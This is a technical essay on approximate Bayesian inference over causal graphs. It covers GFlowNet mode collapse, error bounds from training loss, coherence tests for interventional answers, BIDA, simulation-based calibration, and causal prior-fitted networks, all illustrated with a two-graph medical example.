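A posterior can have several modes, which are groups of probable graphs separated by improbable ones. A GFlowNet should sample all of them, but training can leave it sampling only the first one it reaches. *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (Malek, Sharma and Lahlou, 2025) illustrates this with a chain of 100 states. At each state, the sampler either stops or moves to the next. The first and last states have a reward of 101, and all the others have a reward of 1. An ideal sampler would stop at the first state in about 34% of runs (101 of every 300).

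At the start of training, the sampler is equally likely to stop or move on at each state, so it has almost no chance of reaching the last one. It soon learns that the first state has a high reward and stops there more often, which makes the last state even harder to reach. Trained only on its own runs, the sampler took about 190,000 runs to find the last state. The usual remedies, such as adding random moves, were not enough.

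Malek and colleagues add a second GFlowNet that looks for the first one's mistakes. Its reward is

R_aux = R + λL

where L is the main sampler's loss on a run and λ is a weight. The main sampler then trains on a mixture of its own runs and the second sampler's. Earlier work had rewarded the second sampler for novelty instead. Malek and colleagues argue that the loss is a better guide, because a network may already have generalised correctly to states it has never visited.

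In one test, the samplers had to generate balanced sequences of brackets. At length 48, the ordinary sampler produced 54 distinct correct sequences in 16,000 attempts, the novelty-seeking version produced 35, and the loss-guided version produced 7,553. But at length 24, the ordinary sampler produced about twice as many as the loss-guided one.

The evidence for causal graphs is much weaker. Malek and colleagues tested the three methods on 5 to 13 variables and measured how well the arrow probabilities matched the true graph. With 13 variables, the loss-guided sampler scored 0.57 ± 0.07 and the ordinary one 0.56 ± 0.05, where 0.5 is chance. With five variables, the ordinary sampler did better, at 0.72 against 0.57. These scores also don't measure how closely a sampler matches the posterior, because an exact posterior would lose points for spreading its probability over equivalent graphs, while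 a sampler that had lost every mode except the true graph would score perfectly. A comparison with the exact posterior on five variables would have been more informative.

### What a small loss guarantees

When the exact posterior is out of reach, the training loss is the obvious measure of accuracy. A loss of zero on every possible run proves that the sampler is exact, but real training ends with a small positive loss on the runs it happened to use. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, proved in October 2026 what such a loss implies. Their measure of error is the symmetric Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With S for the sampler's distribution over finished graphs and P for the posterior, it is

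KL(S ‖ P) + KL(P ‖ S), where KL(S ‖ P) = Σ_G S(G) log [S(G) / P(G)]

It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The theorem says that

KL(S ‖ P) + KL(P ‖ S) ≤ c · √(2 · κ · L)

L is the expected training loss. For trajectory balance, it is half the squared log-ratio between the two sides of the balance condition, averaged over the distribution of training runs.

The other two terms compare two ways of producing a run. One is to let the sampler build a graph. The other is to draw a finished graph from the exact posterior and remove its arrows one by one, following the backward probabilities, until the graph is empty. For a perfect sampler, both produce every run equally often. The factor c adds up the differences in probability over all runs, so it is at most 2. (For detailed balance, the same calculation applies to steps instead of runs, and c can be larger.)

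The coverage factor, κ, is the largest ratio, across all runs, of a run's share of the total difference c to how often that run occurs in training. κ is large if training rarely uses a run on which the sampler is badly wrong.

Suppose the doctor's sampler draws graph A with probability 0.7 instead of 0.6, and graph B with probability 0.3 instead of 0.4. The symmetric KL divergence is 0.044 and c is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The table shows how the loss for this fixed sampler changes with the mix of training runs. In each row, the estimate Z takes the value that minimizes the loss.

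| Share of training runs that end in graph B | Loss L | Coverage factor κ | Upper limit on symmetric KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.024 | 1 | 0.044 |
| 10% | 0.0088 | 5 | 0.059 |
| 1% | 0.00097 | 50 | 0.062 |
| 0% | 0 | infinite | none |

Between the first row and the third, the loss falls to 1/25 of its value, although the sampler is just as inaccurate. In the last row, the loss is zero because training has sampled only graph A and Z has adjusted until graph A's equation balances. The same can happen in the chain of 100 states. A sampler that never reached the last state could match all the other rewards perfectly. It would have zero loss on every run, but it would stop at the first state 51% of the time instead of 34% and miss a third of the total probability.

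For whole runs, c is twice the total variation distance between the two ways of producing them. The proof of the theorem, combined with Pinsker's inequality, which relates KL divergence to total variation, shows that the distance between the sampler and the posterior is at most √(κL/2). In the first row of the table, this bound is 0.11 and the true distance is 0.10. The bound can therefore be quite close to the true distance, but calculating it requires κ, which in turn requires the exact posterior.

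Hu and colleagues summarise two earlier results that bound the total variation distance directly. Lei and colleagues (2026) assume that the absolute value of the log-ratio is at most c₀ on every run, including runs not used in training. For trajectory balance, the total variation distance is then at most 1 − e^(−2c₀), which is about 0.10 when c₀ is 0.05. For detailed balance, small errors can add up along a run, so the bound is 1 − e^(−2Nc₀), where N is the length of the longest run. With ten steps and the same c₀, this is about 0.63.

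Lei and colleagues also show that a sampler can have a large loss and still be accurate. For example, if a graph has a posterior probability of 10⁻⁹ and the sampler draws it with probability 10⁻⁶, the log-ratio is 6.9, but the error hardly matters. They offer a statistical certificate of accuracy based on two sets of random runs, one from the sampler and one that must start from graphs drawn from the exact posterior. If those graphs come from only part of the posterior, the certificate covers only that part.

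Silva and colleagues (2025) studied a single violation of flow balance by adding extra flow at one point in a perfectly balanced network and tracing it to the finished objects. Their limits on the total variation distance depend on the scale of the flow and on how much of the target probability lies downstream, so the size of an imbalance does not by itself determine how much error it causes.

### Errors that gradient descent cannot see

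Gradient descent changes the network's weights in whatever direction lowers the loss and stops when no small change helps, though some error may remain. Suppose a badly designed network always gives the arrows X → Y and Y → X the same probability. The best it can do for the doctor is 0.5 and 0.5 instead of 0.6 and 0.4. One log-ratio is then about 0.2 too low and the other about 0.2 too high. No change to the weights can raise one while lowering the other, so the gradient is zero. The loss is still 0.021 if training uses both graphs equally, so checking it reveals the error. An error on runs that training never uses affects neither the gradient nor the loss.

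Hu and colleagues generalise this by splitting the log-ratios into two parts. Small changes in the weights can reduce one part, and the gradient responds to it. The remainder is at right angles to every such change, so it has no effect on the gradient. If ε is the largest size that this remainder can have, then

KL(S ‖ P) + KL(P ‖ S) ≤ c · (√κ · ε + (M/λ) · ‖∇L‖)

where ‖∇L‖ is the length of the gradient. M limits how strongly the weights affect the log-ratios, and λ is small if some combinations of weights have only a weak effect. For a lookup table with a separate adjustable number for every choice, ε is zero, so a flat gradient does imply an exact sampler if coverage is finite. But a lookup table would need an entry for every graph. Neural networks share weights between graphs so that they can generalise, and this sharing can make ε positive. Silva and colleagues found a related limit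 in a common type of graph neural network, which cannot represent some target distributions at all.

Under further assumptions, Hu and colleagues show that the expected symmetric KL divergence after T training steps is at most a constant times ε + 1/√T. Quadrupling the number of training steps therefore halves the 1/√T term but leaves the ε term unchanged. The result assumes that coverage remains adequate throughout training and that λ does not approach zero. Hu and colleagues say both conditions still need checking in practice, particularly for neural networks.

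## How does an error in the graph sampler reach the causal answers?

A network that always gives X → Y and Y → X the same probability draws graph A half the time, although graph A has a posterior probability of 0.6. If the system averages over these draws, its answer for P(y=1 | do(x=1)) is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65 instead of 0.68. Its answer for P(x=1 | do(y=1)) is also 0.65, instead of 0.62. Both answers are wrong, but they add up to 1.3, as coherent answers must when A and B are the only candidates. The coherence test would not detect the error, because the answers are consistent with weights of 0.5 and 0.5.

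The same holds for any system that gives each graph G a fixed probability S(G) and answers every question by exact averaging. Treating S as the posterior reproduces all the answers, so the system is coherent however far S is from the true posterior P. Nobody could tell it apart from a system with a perfect sampler and a different prior by its answers alone. For example, a doctor who has no background knowledge and starts with equal weights on the two graphs would also answer 0.65 and 0.65.

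### A bound on the error

Let a_G be graph G's own answer to a do-query. The error that comes from the sampler is

Σ_G S(G) a_G − Σ_G P(G) a_G = Σ_G [S(G) − P(G)] a_G

The sampler gives some graphs too much probability and others too little. The total excess equals the total shortfall, because both distributions add up to 1, and this common amount is the total variation distance, T. The error is therefore T times the difference between two averages, one over the answers of the overweighted graphs and one over the answers of the underweighted graphs. Both averages lie between the lowest and the highest answer that any graph gives, so

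|error| ≤ T × (highest a_G − lowest a_G)

In the example, T is 0.1 and the graphs' answers are 0.3 apart, so the error is at most 0.03. The error equals this bound when there are only two graphs, and is usually smaller when there are more, because errors on different graphs partly cancel.

The second factor depends on the question. Graphs A and B both give P(y=1 | x=1) = 0.8, so a sampler that draws only these two graphs makes no error on that question. For the probability that two patients in a row respond to do(x=1), the graphs give 0.64 and 0.25, and the error rises to 0.039. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the error on any do-query is at most T.

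The bound does not cover answers that the system updates later. Suppose the exact weight of graph B is 0.001 but the sampler gives it a weight of zero. The first answer is then off by 0.0003. Each patient's failure to respond to do(x=1) is 2.5 times as probable under graph B as under graph A, so after ten failures in a row, the exact weight of B rises to 0.91 and the exact answer falls to 0.53. If the system applies Bayes' rule to the sampler's weights, B's weight remains zero and the system's answer stays at 0.8.

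### From KL divergence to causal answers

The theorem of Hu and colleagues uses the training loss to limit the symmetric KL divergence, J. Pinsker's inequality says that T² is at most half the KL divergence in either direction. Adding the two directions gives

T ≤ ½ √J

For the sampler that draws each graph half the time, J is 0.041 and the formula gives 0.101, barely above the true distance of 0.1.

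The formula's bound can also be very loose. Suppose a third graph has a posterior probability of 0.01, and the sampler draws it once in a million runs but keeps all the other graphs in proportion. The true distance is 0.01, but J is 0.092 because it contains the logarithm of a ratio of 10,000, and the formula gives 0.15. For a question on which the graphs' answers are 0.3 apart, the formula guarantees an error of at most 0.046, but the error cannot exceed 0.003. If the sampler never draws the third graph, J is infinite and the formula guarantees nothing, although the distance is still 0.01.

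### How answers become incoherent

Causal answers can be incoherent only if the weights or the mechanisms change from one question to the next. The table shows how this can happen with the doctor's two answers.

| How the system chooses its graphs | P(y=1 \| do(x=1)) | P(x=1 \| do(y=1)) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.68 | 0.62 | 1.30 |
| One batch of 100 graphs for both questions, 55 of them A | 0.665 | 0.635 | 1.30 |
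| A fresh batch of 100 for each question, with 63 and then 55 of A | 0.689 | 0.635 | 1.324 |
| A sampler that draws A with probability 0.7 for one question and 0.5 for the other | 0.71 | 0.65 | 1.36 |

The simplest cause of error is chance. If a system draws 100 graphs from the exact posterior, the fraction that are graph A has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049. The answer changes by 0.3 as that fraction goes from 0 to 1, so the answer's standard error is about 0.015. If the system draws a new batch of graphs for each question, the sum of the two answers has a standard error of about 0.021. Batches of 10,000 graphs would reduce that to about 0.002.

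An evaluator can easily miss incoherence of this size. About half the time, the sum falls below 1.3, so an evaluator who allows for a hidden common cause would accept it. The limit of 1.4, which holds for all acyclic graphs, is almost five standard errors away. Asking the same question twice is a simpler check, since fresh batches usually give different answers.

Using one batch of graphs for every question removes this cause of inconsistency, and the main method of Giudice and colleagues does this. It draws one set of graphs from an approximate posterior, weights each graph to correct for the approximation, and saves the mechanisms fitted for each graph. It then uses the same graphs and weights for all pairs of causes and effects. The weights are positive and sum to one, so they form a posterior over the sampled graphs. The method still estimates the effects within each graph by random simulation,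 which can leave small mismatches.

A shared batch is no more accurate than a fresh one. In the table, the batch with 55 copies of graph A makes one answer 0.015 too low and the other 0.015 too high, and these errors recur every time the questions are asked. With fresh batches, the errors would average out over many answers. A shared batch can also miss a graph. If a graph with a posterior probability of 0.01 is the only one that predicts a serious harm, a batch of 100 omits it 37% of the time, and every answer from that batch then gives the harm a probability of zero. A larger batch doesn't help if the sampler itself is wrong. A million graphs from the sampler that draws A half the time still give an answer of 0.65.

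A second cause is a sampler that takes the question as an input. This can save work by letting the sampler concentrate on the variables that matter to the question, as the Scientist AI's Explainer would. But two questions that differ only in the intervention should get the same weights, and separate runs of a network may give them different ones. In the last row of the table, the sampler is off by 0.1 in total variation for each question, and larger batches would not bring the sum back to 1.3.

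Such a mismatch puts a lower bound on the system's larger error. The exact answers must add up to 1.3, so if a system's answers add up to 1.36, its two errors add up to 0.06 and at least one of them is 0.03 or more. The evaluator needs the graphs' own answers to calculate this bound, but not their posterior weights.

### Mechanisms fitted graph by graph or question by question

A sampler that draws only graphs, such as DAG-GFlowNet, needs a separate step to fit the mechanisms. Suppose this step gives graph A a value of 0.78 for P(y=1 | x=1) instead of 0.8. The answer for do(x=1) becomes 0.6 × 0.78 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.668, while the answer for do(y=1) remains 0.62. An evaluator who allowed only the two original causal models would call these answers incoherent, because they sum to 1.288 and any weighting of those models gives 1.3. But weighting the altered model A by 0.6 and model B by 0.4 reproduces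 both answers. As long as the system fits each graph once and keeps the result, it is coherent in the wider sense that allows other mechanisms.

Fitting the mechanisms again for each question, however, may give answers that require two different versions of the same graph. Giudice and colleagues also tested a faster method of this kind. For each cause and effect, it fits a new regression of the effect on the cause and the cause's parents, instead of following the influence through the graph one arrow at a time. The fitted curve for X's effect on Y therefore need not match the curves for the arrows between them.

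Both methods were compared with an exact posterior on four variables, using 100 observations. As the number of sampled graphs grew, the method with shared mechanisms came closer to the exact posterior for the effect. The method with separate regressions stayed further away, capturing most of the distribution but understating its variance. Someone might still choose it because it was about 3.5 times as fast.

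### Is BIDA's incoherence harmless?

Kvisgaard and Pensar (2025), in *Bayesian estimation of causal effects from observational categorical data*, separate the two steps deliberately. Their method is a version of BIDA, or Bayesian IDA, which combines IDA's approach with averaging over graphs. It first samples graphs by MCMC. From each graph, it reads off an adjustment set Z, a set of variables that removes the influence of common causes on the chosen pair. It then estimates the effect directly from the records,

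P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

and averages the results according to how often each adjustment set appears. A full Bayesian method would instead compute the effect from the graph's own mechanisms, which can take very long with many categorical variables.

The graph weights and the effects use different priors. Kvisgaard and Pensar note that the priors for all the effects can follow from a single Dirichlet distribution (a standard prior for tables of probabilities) over every combination of values, although each effect appears to have its own prior. The effects' priors are therefore consistent with each other, but the effects can still conflict because this shared distribution leaves out the independences that each graph implies.

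Suppose the graph is the chain X → M → Y, and in the records M equals 1 in 90% of patients with x=1, while Y equals 1 in 80% of patients with m=1 and 20% of those with m=0. Following the arrows gives P(y=1 | do(x=1)) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. BIDA would instead use the share of patients with x=1 who also have y=1. With 50 patients at x=1, that share has a standard error of 0.06 and could well be 0.78, in which case no choice of probabilities for the chain gives all of BIDA's answers. With 5,000 patients at x=1, the standard error would be 0.006, so this kind of mismatch shrinks as records accumulate.

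The problem is worse in the version of BIDA that uses the parents of the cause as the adjustment set. Suppose the doctor has so few records that the graph with no arrows still has a weight of 0.1, with 0.54 on graph A and 0.36 on graph B, and that the estimated frequencies are the usual ones. In the empty graph, BIDA has nothing to adjust for, so it reports the raw frequency of 0.8 for both interventions, although neither has any effect in this graph. Averaged over the three graphs, the answers are 0.692 and 0.638, which imply weights of 0.64 on A and 0.46 on B. These weights add up to more than 1, so the answers are incoherent even if a hidden common cause is allowed.

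The version that Kvisgaard and Pensar prefer uses the smallest sufficient subset of the parents, and sets the effect to zero when no directed path leads from cause to effect. Its two answers are 0.662 and 0.608. The implied weights are 0.54 and 0.36, with the remaining 0.1 on no effect, so the answers are coherent.

Kvisgaard and Pensar tested both versions on random networks of 10 and 20 binary variables, with 300 to 3,000 observations. They gave BIDA and a full Bayesian method called Bestie the same sampled graphs, so the methods differed only in how they estimated the effects. The preferred version was about as accurate as Bestie, while the version that uses all the parents was less accurate, especially with few observations. For 20 variables, BIDA took a couple of seconds and Bestie a couple of minutes.

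The preferred version's incoherence therefore seems harmless for its stated purpose of finding strong effects worth testing in experiments. The incoherence could still mislead an evaluator who treats every mismatch as a fault, so a fair test would have to tolerate differences about as large as the sampling error in the records. Errors in the graph sampler did more damage. On two of nine benchmark networks, the MCMC sampler visited very few graphs and BIDA's estimates were poor.

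### Checking a sampler without the normalising constant

Finding such errors directly seems to require the exact posterior, and hence the sum over all graphs. Ratios avoid this. If the sampler is exact, then for any two graphs G and G′,

log S(G) − log S(G′) = log R(G) − log R(G′)

where R is the reward. The unknown total cancels. For graphs A and B, the right side is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. The sampler that draws each graph half the time gives 0 on the left, so the check exposes an error that the coherence test could not.

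The check works on any graph, including graphs the sampler has never drawn, so it is useful for finding lost modes. An evaluator can take one graph from the sampler and another from a separate MCMC run or an expert, and compare their log-ratios.

The remaining difficulty is to find S(G) for a GFlowNet, because it can build a graph with k arrows in k! different orders. da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, use the formula

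S(G) = average of P(run) / P_B(run | G)

where the average is over runs that take G apart according to the backward probabilities. For each of them, P(run) is the probability that the network would add the same arrows in the opposite order and then stop.

Suppose a graph has two arrows, and the network adds them in one order with probability 0.02 and in the other with probability 0.04. S(G) is then 0.06. A random backward run picks each order with probability ½, and dividing the order's probability by ½ gives an estimate of 0.04 or 0.08, which averages 0.06. A graph with 20 arrows has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, so the average has to come from a sample of them. If the GFlowNet's balance conditions hold exactly, every order gives the same estimate. Large differences between orders are therefore a sign that these conditions don't hold, and they also make the estimate of S(G) less reliable.

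Markov equivalent graphs allow an even simpler check. Under likelihood equivalence, the sampler must keep their prior ratio whatever the observational data, so graph A should appear 1.5 times as often as graph B. In 1,000 draws, A should appear about 600 times, with a standard error of 15, so a sampler that draws it 500 times clearly fails. In larger networks, an evaluator can create test pairs by reversing an arrow between two variables that otherwise have the same parents, which always gives an equivalent graph. Deleu and colleagues counted how many different members of each equivalence class their GFlowNet drew, but this count does not show whether the members appear in the right proportions.

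Experimental data change the expected ratio. After one success under do(x=1), the ratio of A to B should be 1.5 × 0.8/0.5 = 2.4. Some interventions alter a variable's mechanism without fixing its value, and Kuipers and Moffa represent these as extra nodes in the graph. If such a node, I, points into X, graph A becomes I → X → Y and graph B becomes I → X ← Y. These graphs imply different independences, so they are no longer equivalent. The equivalence check also compares graphs only within one class, so a sampler that misses a whole class can still pass.

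To summarise errors over many graphs, da Silva and colleagues propose flow consistency in subgraphs (FCS). For a small random set of objects, FCS rescales the sampler's probabilities and the rewards so that each add up to 1, then computes the total variation distance between the two resulting distributions. It averages this distance over many sets. If every set of the chosen size has some chance of selection, FCS is zero only when the sampler is exact. In tests on generating sets and sequences, its rank correlation with the true total variation distance was 0.99 and 0.90 respectively, and it took up to a thousand times less computing. In practice, the sets come from sampled runs, so FCS can miss objects that those runs seldom reach.

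A bad sampler can get a perfect score on more common measures. One divides the samples' average reward by the average reward under the exact distribution and caps the result at 100%. In da Silva and colleagues' tests, two GFlowNet variants that sample from the wrong distribution scored 100% on this measure, while a standard GFlowNet that had learned its target well scored between 81% and 97%. A sampler that always returned graph A would also score 100%, and the doctor would get an answer of 0.8.

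None of these ratio checks gives a guaranteed limit on the error of a causal answer. Lei, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Stable GFlowNets with Probabilistic Guarantees*, provide one with their statistical certificate. If the two sides of the trajectory-balance condition differ by at most c in logarithm on all m runs from exact posterior draws and all n runs from the sampler, then with confidence 1 − 2α,

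T ≤ e^(2c) − 1 + log(1/α)/m + log(1/α)/n

With 1,000 runs of each kind, c = 0.05 and 95% confidence, T is at most 0.113. If the graphs' answers to a do-query differ by 0.3, the sampler's error is at most 0.034. Obtaining 1,000 exact posterior draws is hard when the problem is too large to solve exactly.

### Simulation-based calibration

If a program draws a causal model from the prior and uses it to generate a dataset, that model is a draw from the exact posterior given the dataset. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) use this fact to test samplers in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*. The program runs the sampler on the simulated data, computes some quantity for each sampled model, and records the rank of the true model's value among the sampled models' values. It repeats this for many datasets. If the sampler is exact, every rank is equally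 likely.

The quantity can be the answer to a do-query, so the test covers errors in the graphs and in the mechanisms together. In the doctor's case, the program would draw graph A 60% of the time. Suppose the sampler returns one graph for each dataset, and a coin toss settles ties. With an exact sampler, the true model's answer for do(x=1) ranks above the sampled answer half the time. With the sampler that draws A and B equally often, it ranks higher 55% of the time, a difference that 1,000 datasets would usually reveal. With more draws per dataset, the pattern of ranks also shows the kind of error. Too many ranks at both extremes mean the sampler is overconfident, and too many in the middle mean its answers are too spread out.

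Testing a GFlowNet on 1,000 datasets takes 1,000 training runs if it must be retrained for each one. With amortized inference, the test would need much less computation. The test result is also an average over datasets generated from the prior, so a sampler can pass and still do badly on the real dataset.

A sampler that ignores the data and always draws from the prior also passes simulation-based calibration, because the true model comes from the prior too. For the same reason, calibrated answers can be incoherent. Suppose the doctor has seen one success under do(x=1), and the system has a separate sampler for each question. If one sampler uses the success and the other ignores it, the answers are 0.712 for do(x=1) and 0.62 for do(y=1). Both samplers would pass, but the answers add up to 1.332.

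## What happens when a network answers causal questions without any graph?

Amortized inference trains one network on many datasets, so the network does not need retraining for each new one. An end-to-end predictor also avoids producing a posterior over graphs. It takes a dataset and a do-query and returns an answer directly.

### Training on simulated experiments

Dhir and colleagues built a predictor of this kind, MACE-TNP (Model-Averaged Causal Estimation Transformer Neural Process). It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. For each training task, a program draws a graph from a prior, draws mechanisms for it, and generates between 50 and 750 observations. It then picks a variable at random, sets it to a series of random values, and simulates the consequences with the same graph and mechanisms.

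The network receives the observations, which variable was set and to what values, but never the graph. It predicts the distribution of another variable, and its loss falls as it gives more probability to the simulated outcomes. After training, it answers a question about a new dataset in a single pass. The mix of training tasks implicitly defines the prior. To train a network for the doctor, the program would draw graph A in 60% of tasks and graph B in 40%.

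### Why the best possible network returns the posterior mixture

In the doctor's case, both graphs generate any given set of patient records with the same probability. Among all the training tasks that contain a particular dataset, graph A is therefore behind 60% and graph B behind 40%. In these tasks, y=1 follows do(x=1) with a frequency of 0.68, which is the posterior mixture's answer. The network has the same input each time and must give one answer, q, so its average loss is

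−0.68 log q − 0.32 log(1 − q)

This is lowest at q = 0.68. For any dataset D and intervention, if P is the posterior mixture and q is the network's predicted distribution, the average loss is

−Σ_y P(y | do(x), D) log q(y) = H(P) + KL(P ‖ q)

The entropy H(P) does not depend on the network, and the KL divergence is zero only if q equals P. The network therefore never has to calculate the weights of the graphs, because the training tasks already contain them as frequencies.

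Dhir and colleagues cite proofs that, with unlimited tasks and unlimited capacity, the loss reaches its minimum only if the network has learned the exact posterior answers. The program can generate as many tasks as the available computing power allows, but the network's limited capacity is harder to overcome, and training may stop short of the minimum. The loss is also an average over tasks, so errors on datasets that the program rarely generates hardly affect it.

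It is also hard to tell how close a network's loss is to its minimum. A GFlowNet's loss is zero when its balance conditions hold, but here the minimum is the entropy, which is unknown without the exact posterior. In the doctor's case, the loss is 0.627 for the correct answer of 0.68 and 0.629 for 0.65.

### How accurate is MACE-TNP?

The most informative test uses two variables with linear effects and Gaussian noise, because the exact posterior has a formula. The prior gives equal probability to an arrow in either direction and to no arrow. In one version, the noise variances are known and equal, which makes the direction identifiable. In the other, they are unknown and the prior treats the two directions symmetrically, so no amount of observational data can tell them apart.

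In both versions, the KL divergence between the answer computed from the exact posterior and the network's answer approached zero as the number of observations grew. When the causal direction was identifiable, the network's answer also approached the true effect of the intervention. When it was not, the answer correctly kept two peaks, one for each direction. Adding five experimental observations to the input brought the answer closer to the truth, and adding 50 or more let the network recover the true effect from little or no observational data.

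MACE-TNP makes larger errors on small datasets partly because it describes its answers with a mixture of Gaussian curves, while the exact answers in the second version are mixtures of Student-t curves, which have heavier tails. The two kinds of curve become more alike as data accumulate.

With three variables, the correct answer also depends on the role of the third, Z. If Z causes both X and Y, the answer averages P(y | x, z) over P(z), but if Z lies on the path from X to Y, it averages over P(z | x). MACE-TNP learned to use the appropriate average without being given the graph. When Z was a hidden common cause, the distance between the network's predictions and the true effect levelled off above zero.

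For harder problems, no exact posterior is available, so Dhir and colleagues scored each method on the probability it gave to the true outcomes. A lower score is better and means the method gave those outcomes a higher probability.

| Test data | MACE-TNP | Best method that averages over graphs | Method that picks one graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 variables, Gaussian process mechanisms | 563.9 | 628.5 | 749.4 |
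| 3 variables, neural network mechanisms | 527.9 | 588.0 | 815.6 |
| 20 variables | 660.4 | 686.3 | 942.7 |
| 40 variables | 665.8 | 683.0 | 986.0 |
| 11 proteins, real experiments | 998.9 | 1000.9 | 1763.7 |

The method of Giudice and colleagues, which samples graphs by MCMC, comes second in the first row. DECI, which learns a distribution over graphs but only a single estimate of each mechanism, comes second in the others. The protein result is effectively a tie, since the standard errors exceed 100, but it is still a good result for a network trained only on simulated data.

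The simulated tests favour MACE-TNP, because the test data came from the same program as its training data. A network trained on neural network mechanisms scored 678.0 on the Gaussian process data, worse than all four methods that average over graphs. Training on both kinds of mechanism lowered the score to 583.9. The network's prior therefore limits its accuracy, and a user cannot inspect that prior by looking at the answers.

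### Causal prior-fitted networks

Networks that learn Bayesian prediction from simulated datasets are also called prior-data fitted networks, or PFNs. The best-known example, TabPFN, fills in missing entries in ordinary tables and does not represent interventions. Several groups have adapted the idea to causal questions. Danisman, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks*, explain that these causal versions differ mainly in the causal models their priors allow.

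| Network | Causal models in the training tasks | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Do-PFN | Broad range of graphs, including hidden common causes | Distribution of the outcome under treatment or no treatment |
| Use What You Know | Similar, with optional partial knowledge of the graph as an input | The same |
| CausalPFN | Treatment depends only on recorded covariates | Distribution of the average outcome for patients with given covariates |
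| CausalFM | A separate prior for each set of identifying assumptions | Distribution of the treatment effect |

Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, trained a small network of 7.3 million parameters for 48 hours on one graphics card. It predicted the outcomes of interventions about as well as methods given the true graph. When a hidden common cause made the effect impossible to identify, its predictions were appropriately wide and correctly calibrated, while in identifiable cases it was slightly underconfident. Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, left Do-PFN out of their comparison because its set-up allows for unidentifiable effects, which leads it to overestimate uncertainty. The extra uncertainty is appropriate unless the user already knows that there are no hidden common causes, in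 which case it is a drawback.

Two other papers describe the same target as MACE-TNP. *Use What You Know* (2026) states it as an average over the posterior on causal models. *ACTIVA* (2025) trains a different kind of network, a variational autoencoder, and under idealized conditions this training aims at a mixture over the causal models that fit the observations.

Suppose the doctor gives CausalPFN the patient records and names X as the treatment. CausalPFN's prior rules out hidden common causes and any effect of the outcome on the treatment. With no covariates, the causal answer therefore equals the observed frequency, and an ideal CausalPFN would return 0.8. It would also return 0.8 if the doctor named Y as the treatment. The two answers add up to 1.6, which exceeds the limit of 1.4 that holds for every acyclic graph. More training would not remove this inconsistency, because naming a different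 treatment changes the prior. CausalPFN is meant for users who know which variable is the treatment, and its answers are valid only when its assumptions hold.

### Prior-induced confounding bias

Melnychuk and colleagues found a subtler problem with these priors. They studied average treatment effects in cases where every common cause of treatment and outcome is on record, so that enough data would reveal the true effect. Their measure of confounding is the difference between that effect and a raw comparison of the two groups:

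Δ = E[Y | do(A=1)] − E[Y | do(A=0)] − (E[Y | A=1] − E[Y | A=0])

where A is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the rest. In the aspirin example, Δ is large, because the raw comparison makes the drug look harmful. When Melnychuk and colleagues drew 512 datasets from each of the priors behind TabPFN, CausalPFN and CausalFM, Δ was nearly always close to zero. One reason is that a prior which draws the mechanisms for treatment and outcome separately seldom makes both depend strongly on the same covariates.

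A network that trains on such datasets learns that raw comparisons are usually about right, so its estimates lean towards them. Melnychuk and colleagues call this prior-induced confounding bias. As data accumulate, the bias may shrink too slowly for the stated uncertainty to be correct, and with some priors it may never disappear. An exact Bayesian calculation with the same prior would have the same bias, so approximation error is not the cause. The bias can also affect many answers at once without making them incoherent.

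The correction uses the network's errors on the recorded patients. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be a patient's predicted outcomes with and without treatment, and π the probability that this patient receives treatment. The corrected effect is the average over patients of

μ₁ − μ₀ + (A − π) / (π(1 − π)) × (Y − μ_A)

Suppose half of all patients receive treatment at random, and the network predicts a success rate of 0.7 for them when the actual rate is 0.8. Its prediction for untreated patients is correct. The error for treated patients averages 0.1, and each treated patient has a weight of 1/0.5 = 2. Averaged over all patients, the correction adds 0.5 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.1 to the estimated effect, which is the amount by which the network underestimated it.

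To correct the whole posterior rather than a single estimate, the method needs samples of entire functions, such as the outcome for every kind of patient. A PFN gives a separate prediction for each patient, and many posteriors over functions fit the same predictions. One way to choose among them is to draw an outcome from the network's prediction, add it to the data, predict again and repeat. This works only if the prediction does not drift on average, a condition known as the martingale property. The doctor's exact answers meet it because a new result does not change the graphs' weights on average. Melnychuk and colleagues note that PFNs often violate it, so they use the network only for the first prediction and a simpler statistical model for the updates.

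Melnychuk and colleagues tested the correction ten times on each of 77 benchmark datasets and recorded which version came closest to the uncertainty of a standard efficient estimator. With TabPFN, one of the two corrected versions came closest in 71% of runs, and one of the two uncorrected versions did in the other 29%. With CausalPFN, the uncorrected version came closest in 54% or 40% of runs, depending on a setting, and one of two corrected versions did in the rest. They suggest that CausalPFN gained less because its prior already suited the amount of confounding in these datasets. The correction also applies to one effect at a time, so corrected answers to different questions are not guaranteed to still come from one posterior.

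### Two outcomes for the same patient

Even the answers to do(x=1) and do(x=0) may not come from a single posterior. Most causal PFNs train on one outcome per simulated patient, so they learn the distribution of Y with and without the intervention, but not how the two outcomes are related. To estimate how many patients would benefit, a user has to assume a relationship, and Danisman and colleagues point out that the default assumption is independence.

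Suppose graph A works as in the earlier example with response variables. Setting X to 1 instead of 0 then causes the second condition in 60% of patients and never prevents it. Under graph B, X has no effect on the second condition. The exact answers are 0.68 for do(x=1) and 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.32 for do(x=0). The table shows what each approach implies about individual patients.

| | Intervention causes the condition | Intervention prevents it | No difference |
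|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mixture | 36% | 0% | 64% |
| The two answers treated as independent | 46% | 10% | 44% |

Under either graph, the intervention cannot prevent the condition in anyone, but assuming the two outcomes are independent gives a 10% probability that it does. Part of this error comes from ignoring that both outcomes belong to the same patient, and the rest comes from ignoring that the same unknown graph governs both. Knowing how the outcomes correlate within each graph would correct only the first part.

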